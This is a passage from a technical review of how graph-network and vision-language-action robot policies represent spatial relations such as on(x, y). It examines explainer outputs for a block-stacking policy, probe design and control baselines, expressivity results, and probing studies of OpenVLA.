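If the explainer keeps *x* or *y* instead of *z*, all heights become 0, every block gets a probability of one third, and the objective is 1.10. The best single edge is therefore the one between red and green, with height as the feature. The explanation would be that "red was chosen because of its relationship with green; the most important feature was *z*."

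But red rests on blue and does not touch green. The explainer selects green because it differs most from red in height, so comparing those two blocks comes closest to reproducing the policy's choice. That is a fair account of the policy, but a reader expecting to learn about stacking could easily mistake it for a claim about which block supports which.

### What the explainer found

The researchers used the explainer to find out why the gated network did so badly at building three stacks of three. They trained each architecture on either five or 15,000 demonstrations. The table in the longer paper lists the two most important features in each case. Judging by the accompanying text, the first concerns the choice of block and the second the choice of goal:

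| Architecture | 5 demonstrations | 15,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | *z*, unfilled | *z*, unfilled |
| Gated | *y*, *z* | *y*, *z* |
| GCN | *z*, *z* | *z*, *z* |
| GraphSage | *z*, unfilled | *z*, *z* |

"Unfilled" refers to the flag that tells the network whether a goal is free, and *y* is a horizontal coordinate.

The best argument for the explainer is that its output matched specific mistakes. The gated network relied on the height of a goal but not on whether the goal was free. In the three-stack task, it tried to put a block in a full goal and knocked over a half-built tower. The GCN trained on five demonstrations also relied on goal height, and it tried to place blocks in the lowest goal even when that goal was occupied. GraphSage, which the text describes as relying on the flag, always chose an empty goal. An engineer could use this to look for the fault in how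 the network chooses goals, even without knowing exactly what it computes.

The table and the text disagree on two of the eight entries. According to the text, the GCN's second feature changed from height to "unfilled" with 15,000 demonstrations, and its performance improved. This would be the most convincing result of the analysis, because the reported feature and the behaviour would have changed together within a single architecture. But the table lists height for both amounts of data. GraphSage relied on "unfilled" for both amounts according to the text, but the table lists height at 15,000. If the table is right, GraphSage improved with more data even though "unfilled" was no longer one of its two most important features.

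The results differ again in the workshop version, where the gated network relied on *x* and *y*, while the other three relied on *z* and "unfilled". The training data also differed, so both results can be correct. In both versions, the network that generalised worst stood out in the explainer's output because of a horizontal coordinate.

### Do important inputs amount to a learned relation?

Lin and colleagues concluded that the better networks had learned features relevant to the task, and that the gated network had learned spatial rules that work only for single stacks. The explainer's output supports only part of this. Height is an input that a network could use in many ways. It might pick the highest block, pick any block above a certain height, or combine height with horizontal position to work out which block rests on which. The explainer would output *z* in all three cases.

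The edges don't settle what the policy learned either. In the graphs that Ying and colleagues studied, an edge represents a fact about the world, such as a bond between two atoms or a reply from one user to another. The stacking policy's graph connects every pair of nodes, whether or not the objects touch, so an important edge shows only that a message between two nodes affected the choice. Lin and colleagues took it as a good sign that the important edges always included some connected to the selected block. But a block's score can depend only on messages that reach it, so a policy following a much cruder rule would probably show the same pattern.

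"Unfilled" comes closer to a relation, because a goal is filled when a block is in it. But a program outside the network computes this and supplies it as an input flag. The networks that relied on the flag had learned to use a precomputed relation, which is useful but different from discovering it from positions.

Setting removed features to 0 also causes a problem because 0 is a meaningful value. For the flag, it means that a goal is free or that a block is not yet in place. Every flag is 0 at the start of a trial, so removing the flag then changes nothing and the explainer can't detect its importance. Halfway through, removing it makes every goal look free. In the workshop version, a type of 0 stands for the cover of a box, so removing the type turns every node into a cover. Ying and colleagues had noticed that masking with zeros can miss important features whose values are close to 0,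 so their method replaces a removed feature with values drawn from the data.

The result for the gated network is also hard to interpret. All blocks in a straight tower have almost the same *x* and *y*, so a policy that chose by *y* alone could tell moved blocks from unmoved ones but could not find the top of the remaining tower. Yet in the longer paper all four architectures, including the gated one, rebuilt nine-block towers at least 85% of the time. The gated network must have used something besides *y* to choose blocks, which an explanation limited to one feature per choice omits. The explainer also ran on a scene with three stacks, where *y* distinguishes one tower from another. The importance of *y* there may reflect the network's choice of tower rather than a rule it learned from single towers.

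Lin and colleagues observed that the gated network tends to overfit to small datasets. But when it was trained on 15,000 demonstrations, 3,000 times as many, it relied on the same two features and did no better on three stacks, which suggests that too little data was not the cause. They also proposed, more plausibly, that the network had overfitted to single stacks, the only kind in the training data. However, the other three architectures learned from the same data, and two of them solved the three-stack task perfectly, so something about the gated architecture must contribute. A comparison of four networks can't show what it is. The evidence linking reliance on "unfilled" to good generalisation comes from the same four networks, which also differ in how they combine messages.

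A more direct test would change one input in an otherwise identical scene. For example, an experimenter could mark a full goal as free and check whether the policy selects it. If it does so in many scenes, the flag controls the choice. The minimal pairs with matched heights would test stacking in the same way.

The policy also seems to depend on absolute position. Before running it on the real arm, Lin and colleagues converted the real coordinates into ones like those in the training data, and they noted that the two should have a similar scale and distribution. A policy that used only relations between objects would not need the positions to match. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared absolute and relative positions as inputs in video games. When they gave a network each object's position relative to the player instead of its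 position on the screen, its score across 13 Atari games roughly doubled. On modified versions of the games, it lost 4% of its score, while the network with absolute positions lost 30%. Playing games differs from moving a robot arm, but the difficulty is similar, because a network with absolute coordinates has to learn the same response again for each place where a situation can occur.

### When the highest block is the wrong one

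Di Felice and colleagues tested a graph policy on a task where the robot cannot choose its next cube by height alone. Cubes of several colours stand in several stacks, and each cube must go to a goal of its own colour. If the highest cube has no free goal yet, the robot has to take one from the top of a lower stack, so the policy has to identify the top of each stack.

Each node has an additional input, called reachability, that gives the network part of the answer. It is 1 for a cube that is the highest in its stack and has a matching goal ready, and it also marks the goals that are ready. With this input, policies trained on 1,000 demonstrations of up to 12 cubes made the correct choice every time in tests with 18 cubes. Without it, the same kind of policy was right only 18% of the time with four cubes and 6% with eight. After each mistake the test continued from the correct state, so a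 single early error can't explain these low scores.

The coordinates contain enough information to work out which cube is on top. Di Felice and colleagues expected the network to be able to learn this from height, but found that relying on it to do so made training harder and the policy less robust. Their result makes it risky to infer from Lin and colleagues' success on simpler stacks that those networks had learned the relation, because a similar network needed a program to supply it once choosing the highest block no longer worked. A graph network might still have learned the relation with a different architecture or more training.

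### Later graph policies

Researchers have built many policies since 2021 that represent objects separately, but most evidence about them concerns performance. In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a policy from camera images on tasks with three objects, and it generalised to similar tasks with more than ten. The method can also handle goals in which objects depend on one another, such as those that require moving objects in a certain order. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works that use a graph-structured network. One is the stacking policy, and the other builds its graph from the robot's body and joints.

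Work on explaining policies has mostly taken other directions. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023) adapts methods that measure how much each input affects a decision and displays the results as heat maps, but its policies are not graph networks. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) tests explainers for graph networks on policies that coordinate teams of robots, and finds that these explainers could potentially identify which robots influence one another. What an edge mask measures is closer to influence between robots than to a relation such as "on", because influence only concerns whether information from one robot affects the other.

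*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses results from logic to predict which features a graph network can learn for planning problems whose inputs already include predicates. The trained networks succeeded and failed where the theory predicted. The stacking policy takes coordinates as inputs instead of predicates, so this analysis doesn't directly apply to it.

Mattes and colleagues provide recent behavioural evidence that a policy can learn which blocks must be placed before others. One of their networks chooses the next cube, and others adapt a skill that originally moved a single cube. The choosing network takes positions relative to each cube as input and learns only from reward. They also replaced it with a fixed rule that picks the nearest cube whose goal is ready, as determined by a program. On towers, the two did about equally well, with average success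 rates of 0.85 for the fixed rule and 0.82 for the learned network. On pyramids, where a cube may need two others beneath it, the fixed rule reached 0.19, while the learned network reached 0.47 without a program to determine which goals were ready. The network must have learned something about the order of construction, perhaps by representing which cubes support which, or by learning that low goals near other unplaced cubes should come first.

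## How can a relation be read out of a graph network?

Success rates and edge masks leave open whether a network such as the stacking policy ever computes on(red, blue). A probe can look for the relation in the activations, but the experimenter has to choose which activations to give it, because a graph network has no single place for a relation between two objects. The relation might appear in:

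- red's own vector, if it includes something about the block underneath
- the vectors of red and blue taken together
- an attention weight, if red gives most of its weight to the block it rests on
- the message that one block sends to the other

The update formulas rule some of these out.

### What one block can send another

In GraphSage, the variant that takes a plain average, node $j$ contributes $\theta_2 h_j / |N(i)|$ to node $i$. Every node in the stacking policy's graph is connected to all the others, so in a graph of $n$ nodes each has $n-1$ neighbours, and the contribution is the same whichever node receives it. If $S$ is the sum of all $n$ vectors, the update becomes

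$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\big(\theta_1 - \tfrac{\theta_2}{n-1}\big)\,h_i^{(l-1)} + \tfrac{\theta_2}{n-1}\,S^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Each node combines its own vector with one total that all nodes share. In the earlier scene with two towers, red sits on blue, blue sits on green, and yellow sits on white. Blue sends the same message to red as to yellow, although only red rests on it. The same happens in the GCN if all its edges have equal weights, and in the gated network, which also starts from a plain sum. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara, 2026) proves something similar for linear attention, a form of attention that takes little compute and in which each node also receives information from the others only through global sums.

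A relation between two particular blocks can therefore arise only when a node's own vector is combined with the pooled total. Suppose one tower always stands on the left of the table and another on the right. One unit could store a block's height if the block is on the left and zero otherwise, and a second unit could do the same for the right. The total would then include a separate value for each tower, and the next update could compare the height of a block on the left with the left tower's value. This scheme depends on where the towers stand, which would be one reason the stacking policy appears to depend on absolute position.

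Attention can weight each pair differently, but the standard graph attention layer is more limited than it looks. It computes the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$ as

$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(\lambda(p \cdot h_i + q \cdot h_j)\big)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are learned vectors and $\lambda$ is an increasing function. For a given receiver $i$, the term $p \cdot h_i$ is constant, so the order of the weights depends only on $q \cdot h_j$. All receivers rank the other nodes in the same order. Red can't give more weight to blue than to white while yellow gives more to white than to blue, so a single attention head can't point every block to its own support. Lin and colleagues used one head. The attention in transformers doesn't have this limit, because it multiplies the two vectors instead of adding a term for each.

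Other architectures compute each message from the nodes at both ends of an edge. In the planning network of *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, a small network takes the vectors of the objects in each true ground atom, such as on(red, blue), and produces a message for each object. These messages can be specific to a pair, but only because the relation was already in the input.

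These formulas also affect how to read the edges in Lin and colleagues' explanations. In a network that averages, the message along an important edge from green to red carries no information about how the two blocks are arranged, since green sends the same message to every other node. Removing the edge also gives the remaining messages more weight in the average.

### Probes for nodes and pairs

A property of one block, such as clear(x), which means that nothing rests on x, needs only a node probe. With $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ to turn a score into a probability, a linear one is

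$$P(\text{clear}(x)) = s\big(w \cdot h_x^{(l)} + b\big)$$

For on(x, y), a probe needs both vectors. It can take them end to end, which in the linear case gives

$$P(\text{on}(x,y)) = s\big(w_1 \cdot h_x^{(l)} + w_2 \cdot h_y^{(l)} + b\big)$$

or it can multiply them, as a bilinear probe does:

$$P(\text{on}(x,y)) = s\big(h_x^{(l)\top} A\, h_y^{(l)} + b\big)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, using labelled scenes. Researchers fit a separate probe at each layer, counting the raw inputs as layer 0, to find where the relation becomes readable. *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (2024) adds probes for paths and larger structures. A path probe would suit above(x, y) in a graph whose edges show which block rests on which.

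The linear probe on a concatenated pair gives a score that is one number for $x$ plus another for $y$. In the scene with two towers, the scores for on(red, blue) and on(yellow, white) must be positive, and those for on(red, white) and on(yellow, blue) negative. But the first two scores have the same total as the last two, because each total contains the same four numbers. The probe must therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong at every layer, however it is trained and however well the network represents stacking. The same problem arises with a single tower of four blocks, because it contains two stacked pairs with no block in common. The probe's failure would therefore not be evidence that the policy fails to encode stacking.

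Adding a hidden layer removes the flaw. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used bilinear probes, and probes with hidden layers applied to concatenated word vectors, to find which word in a sentence each word grammatically depends on. Finding which block each block rests on is a similar task.

### How much does the probe work out for itself?

In a single tower, x is above y whenever x is higher, so a linear probe on the raw inputs can get every pair right by subtracting one height from the other. If a probe at layer 3 also scores 100% on above(x, y), that shows only that the network still encodes the heights after three updates.

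The relation on(x, y) is harder. For aligned cubes with 4 cm sides, the centres must differ by 4 cm in height, to within about a millimetre, and by less than 4 cm in each horizontal direction. A bilinear probe on raw coordinates can't isolate such a small region. Suppose three towers of two cubes stand equally spaced in a row. If the lower cube is fixed as the one in the middle tower, the probe's score is a linear function of the other cube's position. The middle upper cube is halfway between the other two, so its score is the average of theirs. The probe therefore can't give the middle one a positive score and the other two negative scores, as the relation requires.

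Suppose the same kind of probe now succeeds at layer 1. The network must have added something, but it may not have related the blocks to each other. Let $p_x$ be the position of $x$ in centimetres, $z_x$ its height, and $u$ a vector pointing 4 cm straight up. For neatly stacked cubes, on(x, y) holds when the following distance is close to zero:

$$|p_x - p_y - u|^2 = |p_x|^2 + |p_y|^2 - 2\,p_x \cdot p_y - 8z_x + 8z_y + 16$$

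If each block's vector contains its own squared distance from the origin and a constant, a bilinear probe can compute everything on the right-hand side by itself. A network could compute those squares, at least roughly, without passing messages between blocks. So the probe should have to beat both a baseline that uses the raw inputs and one that applies a similar nonlinear function to each block separately.

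A node probe for clear(x) gives more direct evidence. In the two-tower scene, blue and yellow are both 6 cm high, but only blue has another block on it. Their input vectors differ in horizontal position, but this doesn't help the probe if the towers swap places from scene to scene. Suppose the flags that mark a block as in place are also the same. If a linear node probe can tell blue from yellow at layer 2 but not at layer 0, the messages must have supplied information about the other blocks.

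### Ruling out easier explanations

A relation such as on(x, y) is false for far more pairs of objects than it is true for. In a tower of nine blocks, it is true for eight of the 72 ordered pairs, so a probe that always predicts "false" is right 89% of the time. Researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with this majority-class baseline. They can also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random true case higher than a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

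An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful baseline. Even with random weights, it mixes the blocks' vectors and applies nonlinear functions to them, which gives a probe many new features to use. If the probe does equally well on the untrained network, the policy's training didn't make the relation decodable.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test of how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, by having them find a word's part of speech and the word it depends on.

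| Probe | Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Dependence between words | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | Dependence between words | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The hidden layer improved accuracy on pairs by 3.3 points, but the probe learned the random rule slightly better than the real one. Shrinking the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

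*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probing method scored 74% on a control task with random labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method was highly selective. A network's activations may preserve each word's identity so clearly that even a weak probe can look up a random label. The same could happen with blocks, since their vectors may preserve exact coordinates. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

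The blocks in the stacking policy have no names to attach random labels to, but a control can use their height instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls based on position for a similar problem in language models. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed, and success was more common for states from early positions. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

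For clear(x), the experimenter could shuffle the labels among blocks at the same height. A probe that reads only height would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, whereas one that reads whether something rests on the block should do better on the real ones. This works only if the scenes include both covered and uncovered blocks at each height, which towers of different sizes would provide.

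Finally, the test scenes should include numbers of blocks that were absent from the probe's training data. Suppose a network stores each block's height minus the average height of the others, measured in blocks. In towers of three, four and five, the top block's value is 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the value of the block below it is 0, 0.67 and 1.25. A probe that classifies a block as clear if its value exceeds 1.4 is correct for every block in these towers. In a tower of six, the second block from the top has a value of 1.8, so the probe wrongly classifies it as clear. Without the six-block tower, the experimenter would conclude that the network represents clear(x), when it stores only relative height.

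A relation that passes all these tests is decodable, but the policy might still not use it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, decoded "above" or "below" from a vision-language model with 94% accuracy. But the model answered questions about that direction no better with the real image (59%) than with a blank grey image (60%). The probe had apparently picked up a habit of answering "above".

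### What a graph network can represent

Some relations can't be decoded because the architecture can't represent them. The Weisfeiler-Leman test is the usual tool for finding such cases. Each node starts with a colour that stands for its input features. In every round, it gets a new colour that records its old one and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour after every round, no ordinary message-passing network can tell them apart.

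Jahin and colleagues compared the colour test with what probes could find in networks that encode optimisation problems as graphs. The probes had to predict, among other things, how many separate pieces a graph has. If the nodes were blocks and edges joined the ones that touch, this would be the number of separate structures on the table. On 300 random graphs, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On graphs that the colour test can't distinguish, such as one long ring and several short ones, $R^2$ fell to −0.01, and probes with hidden layers did no better than linear ones. It rose to 0.51 when the inputs included how likely a random walk is to return to each node. Without those inputs, the probes failed because the information was absent from the networks.

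The stacking policy avoids this problem because the blocks' different coordinates give them different colours from the start. The colour test therefore doesn't rule out the policy representing on(x, y). However, three layers of 64 units may be too small to represent it for every arrangement, and training may not find suitable weights.

Depth matters more if the graph has edges only where one block rests on another, because information then moves one block per layer. In a tower of nine, the bottom block needs eight layers to receive anything about the top one. With three layers, its vector would contain nothing about the top five blocks. A complete graph connects the top and bottom in one layer, but its edges don't show which blocks touch. The planning network in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* passes messages only between objects that appear in the same atom,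 and it uses 30 layers. The paper reports that it can find shortest paths of up to 60 steps, presumably because a node halfway along can receive information from both ends.

Logic gives a more exact description of these limits. The two-variable counting logic, C2, contains formulas that use only the variables x and y, though a formula can use each of them again and again, and it can count. "Second from the left" says that exactly one y is to the left of x. To say that k blocks sit above x in a tower, a formula can build up from the top:

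$$P_0(x) = \text{clear}(x), \qquad P_k(x) = \exists y\,\big(\text{on}(y,x) \wedge P_{k-1}(y)\big)$$

Each step up one block corresponds to one layer of the network. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a network that sends messages only along edges can express exactly the first-order node properties in which each new object is a neighbour of the last. They also proved that a network that adds a summary of all nodes at each layer can express everything in C2.

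Whether a graph network can count objects depends on how it combines messages. Suppose one plank has a single cup and another has two identical cups, and the only edges link each cup to its plank. A network that sums messages can tell the planks apart, but one that averages them can't, because the average of two identical messages is the same as a single message.

Barceló and colleagues left open whether networks with a global summary can express first-order properties beyond C2. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) showed that they can, using specially designed functions, and Funk and Kojelis showed in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026) that ordinary sums are enough. Their example is the property that a graph's arrows form a strict order, as the arrows for above(x, y) do in a single tower. C2 can't state this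 because it takes three variables to say that if red is above blue and blue is above green, then red is above green. A network can check it by counting, because a graph with $n$ nodes is a strict order if and only if it has $\binom{n}{2}$ arrows and $\binom{n}{3}$ routes of two arrows. For a tower of four, that means six arrows and four routes.

This extra power disappears if the number of edges at each node has a fixed limit. Funk and Kojelis show that the network can then express exactly those first-order properties that combine facts about neighbours with counts over the whole graph. This result would usually apply to graphs of touching blocks, since only a limited number of blocks of a given size can touch any one block.

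### A planning network that learned a sum

These theorems describe what a network could represent with some choice of weights. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, by Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, compares the theorems with what a trained network learned. The network estimated the length of the shortest plan, and the policy moved to whichever next state had the lowest estimate. In one version of Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about moving blocks, the task was to clear a given block. With $k$ blocks above it and an empty gripper, the shortest plan takes $2k-1$ actions, since the robot must lift all $k$ blocks and put down all but the last. Training used problems with two to nine blocks, and testing used 12 to 17.

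When the policy combined messages with a smooth maximum, it solved all 306 test problems across 11 tasks, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. The six problems that took extra steps were all from Rovers, where several vehicles have their own maps. A formula for the best plan there must include a vehicle and two places at once, which takes three variables.

The researchers then tried to predict hand-written features, such as the number of blocks above the target, as linear functions of the activations that the network pools over all objects. For the clearing task, the total error over two features was 0.16 on test problems. The features for the task of putting one given block on another were harder to predict, with an error of 0.96 over six features. Two of those features counted the blocks above each target block. When the researchers replaced both counts with their sum, the error fell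 to 0.23. The network seems to have learned the total number of blocks in the way, which is enough to estimate the length of the plan.

This is some of the best evidence that a graph network can compute readable quantities from relations. But on(x, y) was among the network's inputs, so the network didn't have to learn that relation. The study also didn't compare the trained network with an untrained one, so it doesn't show that training made these quantities readable.

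### Probes of molecules and artificial graphs

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, used a fuller set of controls. They probed six networks trained to predict an energy gap in molecules, two of them message-passing networks and four graph transformers. The probes used 100,000 training and 20,000 test molecules, and one set of questions asked whether a molecule contained a particular substructure, such as a benzene ring. Like a stack of blocks, a ring depends on how several parts fit together. A linear probe on the summed raw inputs averaged an AUC of 0.844. The networks scored as follows:

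| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 |

Training made little difference for most of these networks, and for GIN it made the substructures harder to read. GIN can in theory distinguish more graphs than GCN, but after training it did worse than the raw inputs. Without the scores for untrained networks, Graphormer's 0.97 would have looked like evidence that it had learned chemistry. A high score for a stacking policy could easily be misread in the same way.

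Training made more difference to how well probes predicted properties of a molecule's three-dimensional shape. The average $R^2$ rose from 0.083 to 0.589 for TokenGT and from 0.186 to 0.610 for GRPE, though GraphGPS again did slightly better untrained. A probe on the raw inputs predicted how widely a molecule's atoms spread out with an $R^2$ of 0.827, which only two of the transformers beat. The raw-input probe probably did well because larger molecules have more atoms to add up.

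Substructures were easiest to decode in the first layer and became harder to decode towards the output, so probing only the last layer could miss a relation that the network computed earlier. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also built pairs of molecules that differed in one substructure. When they replaced a nitro group with hydrogen, the activations changed in nearly the same direction for every molecule, and a linear probe on these pairs reached an AUC of 0.99 for both networks shown. These pairs have the same weakness as some minimal pairs of scenes, because removing a group also makes the molecule smaller.

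*Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2024) uses a task with a known solution. Each graph contained a three-by-three grid, a small house shape, or both, and the network had to identify the graphs with both. A grid has four squares and a house has one, so a network can solve the task by checking whether a graph has five squares. All the networks were more than 90% accurate, and the best made no errors. Of the properties tested, the number of squares was consistently the easiest to decode with a linear probe.

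But the number of squares largely follows from the yes-or-no answer. If half the graphs contain both shapes, a quarter only a grid and a quarter only a house, a network that stored only its answer would give an $R^2$ of 0.58 for the number of squares. Better evidence comes from one layer of the best network, where graphs with only a grid and graphs with only a house formed separate groups. The task doesn't require the network to distinguish them, and the answer alone would not separate them.

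In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) traced the computation inside a two-layer network. They trained the network to find the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node, and to decide which nodes could be reached from it. The network decided reachability correctly in every test case, and 11 of its 18,432 connections were enough to reproduce 98% of these decisions. Without those 11 connections, it classified every node as reachable.

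The connections showed that the network had no separate procedure for reachability. It multiplied its internal value for distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so it classified a node as reachable whenever that value was below about 9. It would presumably misclassify a reachable node that was far enough away. A probe for "reachable" would have scored perfectly on the network's output, and tests on hundreds of graphs with up to 200 nodes didn't reveal the shortcut either.

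## Are relations decodable from vision-language-action models?

A probe that predicts a spatial relation, such as whether a bowl is on a plate, has to use VLA activations that mix image patches, words and sometimes the state of the arm, because a VLA has no separate vector for each object. Lu and colleagues trained probes that predict such relations from one VLA with more than 90% accuracy, but their scenes varied so little that a probe could have scored as well by recognising the layout. Later experiments have better controls, but they decode positions, distances and movements instead of relations between objects.

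### Ground atoms in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues wanted to connect OpenVLA, an openly available 7-billion-parameter VLA, to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning program. DIARC could then detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is supposedly both on the plate and inside the drawer. Connecting them requires turning OpenVLA's activations into ground atoms while the robot runs. They used a version of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial.

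OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers. Together with the embeddings that enter the first layer, this gives 33 hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. For every hidden state, Lu and colleagues trained one probe on 224 object atoms and another on 12 action atoms, which makes 66 probes. The object atoms used the relations left-of, right-of, in-front-of, behind, on, on-table and inside, and the properties open and turned-on. The action atoms recorded whether the robot had grasped an object and which object it should move towards next. Each probe computes

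$$\hat{y} = s(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $s$ turns each score into a probability, and each row of $W$ belongs to one atom. The atoms on(bowl 1, plate) and on(bowl 2, plate) therefore have separate weights. In the pair probes for graph networks, the same weights have to recognise on(x, y) for every pair of objects. High accuracy in OpenVLA would not show that the model has a common representation of "on", even if the labels were beyond reproach.

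The researchers collected training data by running the policy until it had succeeded five times on each task, for a total of 50 episodes. They kept all frames from an episode in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't score well by memorizing the preceding frame. They also removed labels that hardly ever changed, which eliminated all on-table and turned-on labels because most objects stayed on the table and the stove stayed off.

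The accuracy for each remaining predicate, averaged over its atoms, was above 0.90 at most layers but clearly lower at layer 0, before the language model had done any processing. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to be easiest to decode in early layers and action states in later ones, but found no such order. They suggest that decoding was too easy to reveal any difference between layers, because only the two bowls changed place in their data and the plate was always the destination. Their hypothesis about layers therefore remains untested.

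### What a probe can learn from the layout

A made-up example shows how far the layout alone can take a probe. Suppose each of the ten tasks has one episode of 100 frames, and the plate is to the left of a ramekin. In seven tasks, the bowl that the robot carries is left of the ramekin throughout. In the other three, it starts on the right, the gripper closes on it after frame 40, and it crosses to the left after frame 60. The other bowl never moves, and it is left of the ramekin in seven tasks and right of it in three. A probe for left-of(bowl, ramekin) would then score as follows:

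| Information the probe uses | Carried bowl | Other bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (it always predicts "true") | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| Which task this is | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Which task this is, and whether the gripper is closed | 94% | 100% | 97% |

In the three tasks where the carried bowl crosses over, a probe given only the task predicts "false" throughout and is right for 60 frames out of 100. If it instead switches to "true" when the gripper closes, it is wrong only for the 20 frames between the grasp and the crossing. A linear probe can do this because the bowl always ends up at the plate, so a closed gripper shifts the prediction in the same direction in every task. The network doesn't have to compare the bowl's position with the ramekin's.

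Each task has its own instruction, so a probe can easily identify the task from the instruction. The words "in the top drawer" occur with only one layout, so a probe could predict inside(bowl, drawer) at the start of an episode even if the camera image were blank. Splitting the data by episode doesn't prevent this, because the test episodes have the same ten layouts as the training episodes. Rare relations such as on(bowl, plate) can raise the score further, because Lu and colleagues did not balance the true and false cases, and a probe that always predicts "false" is usually right.

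None of this proves that their probes used the layout. OpenVLA may well represent where the bowl is relative to the ramekin, but an accuracy of 0.90 isn't enough to establish that. Testing the probes on tasks they weren't trained on would be more informative, as would comparing them with a baseline probe that receives only the task number and gripper state.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The probe's AUC was 0.972 when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, as in its training data, but 0.689 when the image was shifted instead. Both tests reused the tasks and starting positions from training, so even the lower score may overstate how well the probe would work on new ones. Mahato and Ren therefore say their results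 show only that the activations can be separated after the fact, not that the probe would predict failures in new episodes.

### Predicting change and reading the arm

Instead of labelling relations, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for information about what would happen next. They averaged the embeddings of all image patches into a single vector $e_t$ for each time step. Their probes then had to predict the change

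$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

from OpenVLA's activations at step $t$, with $K$ set to 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The data came from 400 episodes across four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 66,931 steps in total. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the current embedding alone.

The probes given activations beat this baseline in every case. On LIBERO-Spatial, the best probe's $R^2$ on test data rose from 0.14 for one step ahead to 0.62 for 30 steps. For 10 and 30 steps, the best probes received the current embedding as well as the activations. Middle layers generally worked best, and probes with a hidden layer never did significantly better than linear ones. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of the effect.

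Molinari and colleagues decoded upcoming changes in the image, including the arm's own motion, from OpenVLA's activations, and they conclude that the policy has an internal model of the world. A simpler explanation is that the activations, unlike the current embedding, contain information about the action the policy is about to take. A probe can use that information about where the arm is going to predict part of how the image will change. Averaging over all patches also removes much of the information about where in the image the change occurs, so the result provides little evidence about relations.

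A probe that also receives the planned movements would be less open to this objection. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that earlier work, including the study by Lu and colleagues, concentrated on the current value of a quantity. It proposes giving the probe the activations and a candidate sequence of actions, and having it predict a physical quantity after those actions. For a relation, the probe might have to predict whether on(bowl, plate) would be true after a particular movement. Recognising the starting layout would not be enough, because the answer would also depend on the movement.

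In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) decoded the robot's own state using linear probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The probes predicted the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the movement the policy should make next. They used activations from only the vision-language part of each model, averaged over all tokens, and the researchers reported the best layer for each quantity.

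The gripper's position was easy to decode, with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00. $R^2$ for its orientation ranged from 0.53 to 0.99. Movements were harder to decode, especially on recordings of real robots, where scores were about a third lower than in simulation. Part of this difference may come from the recordings, since people who control a robot by hand don't always make the same movement in the same situation.

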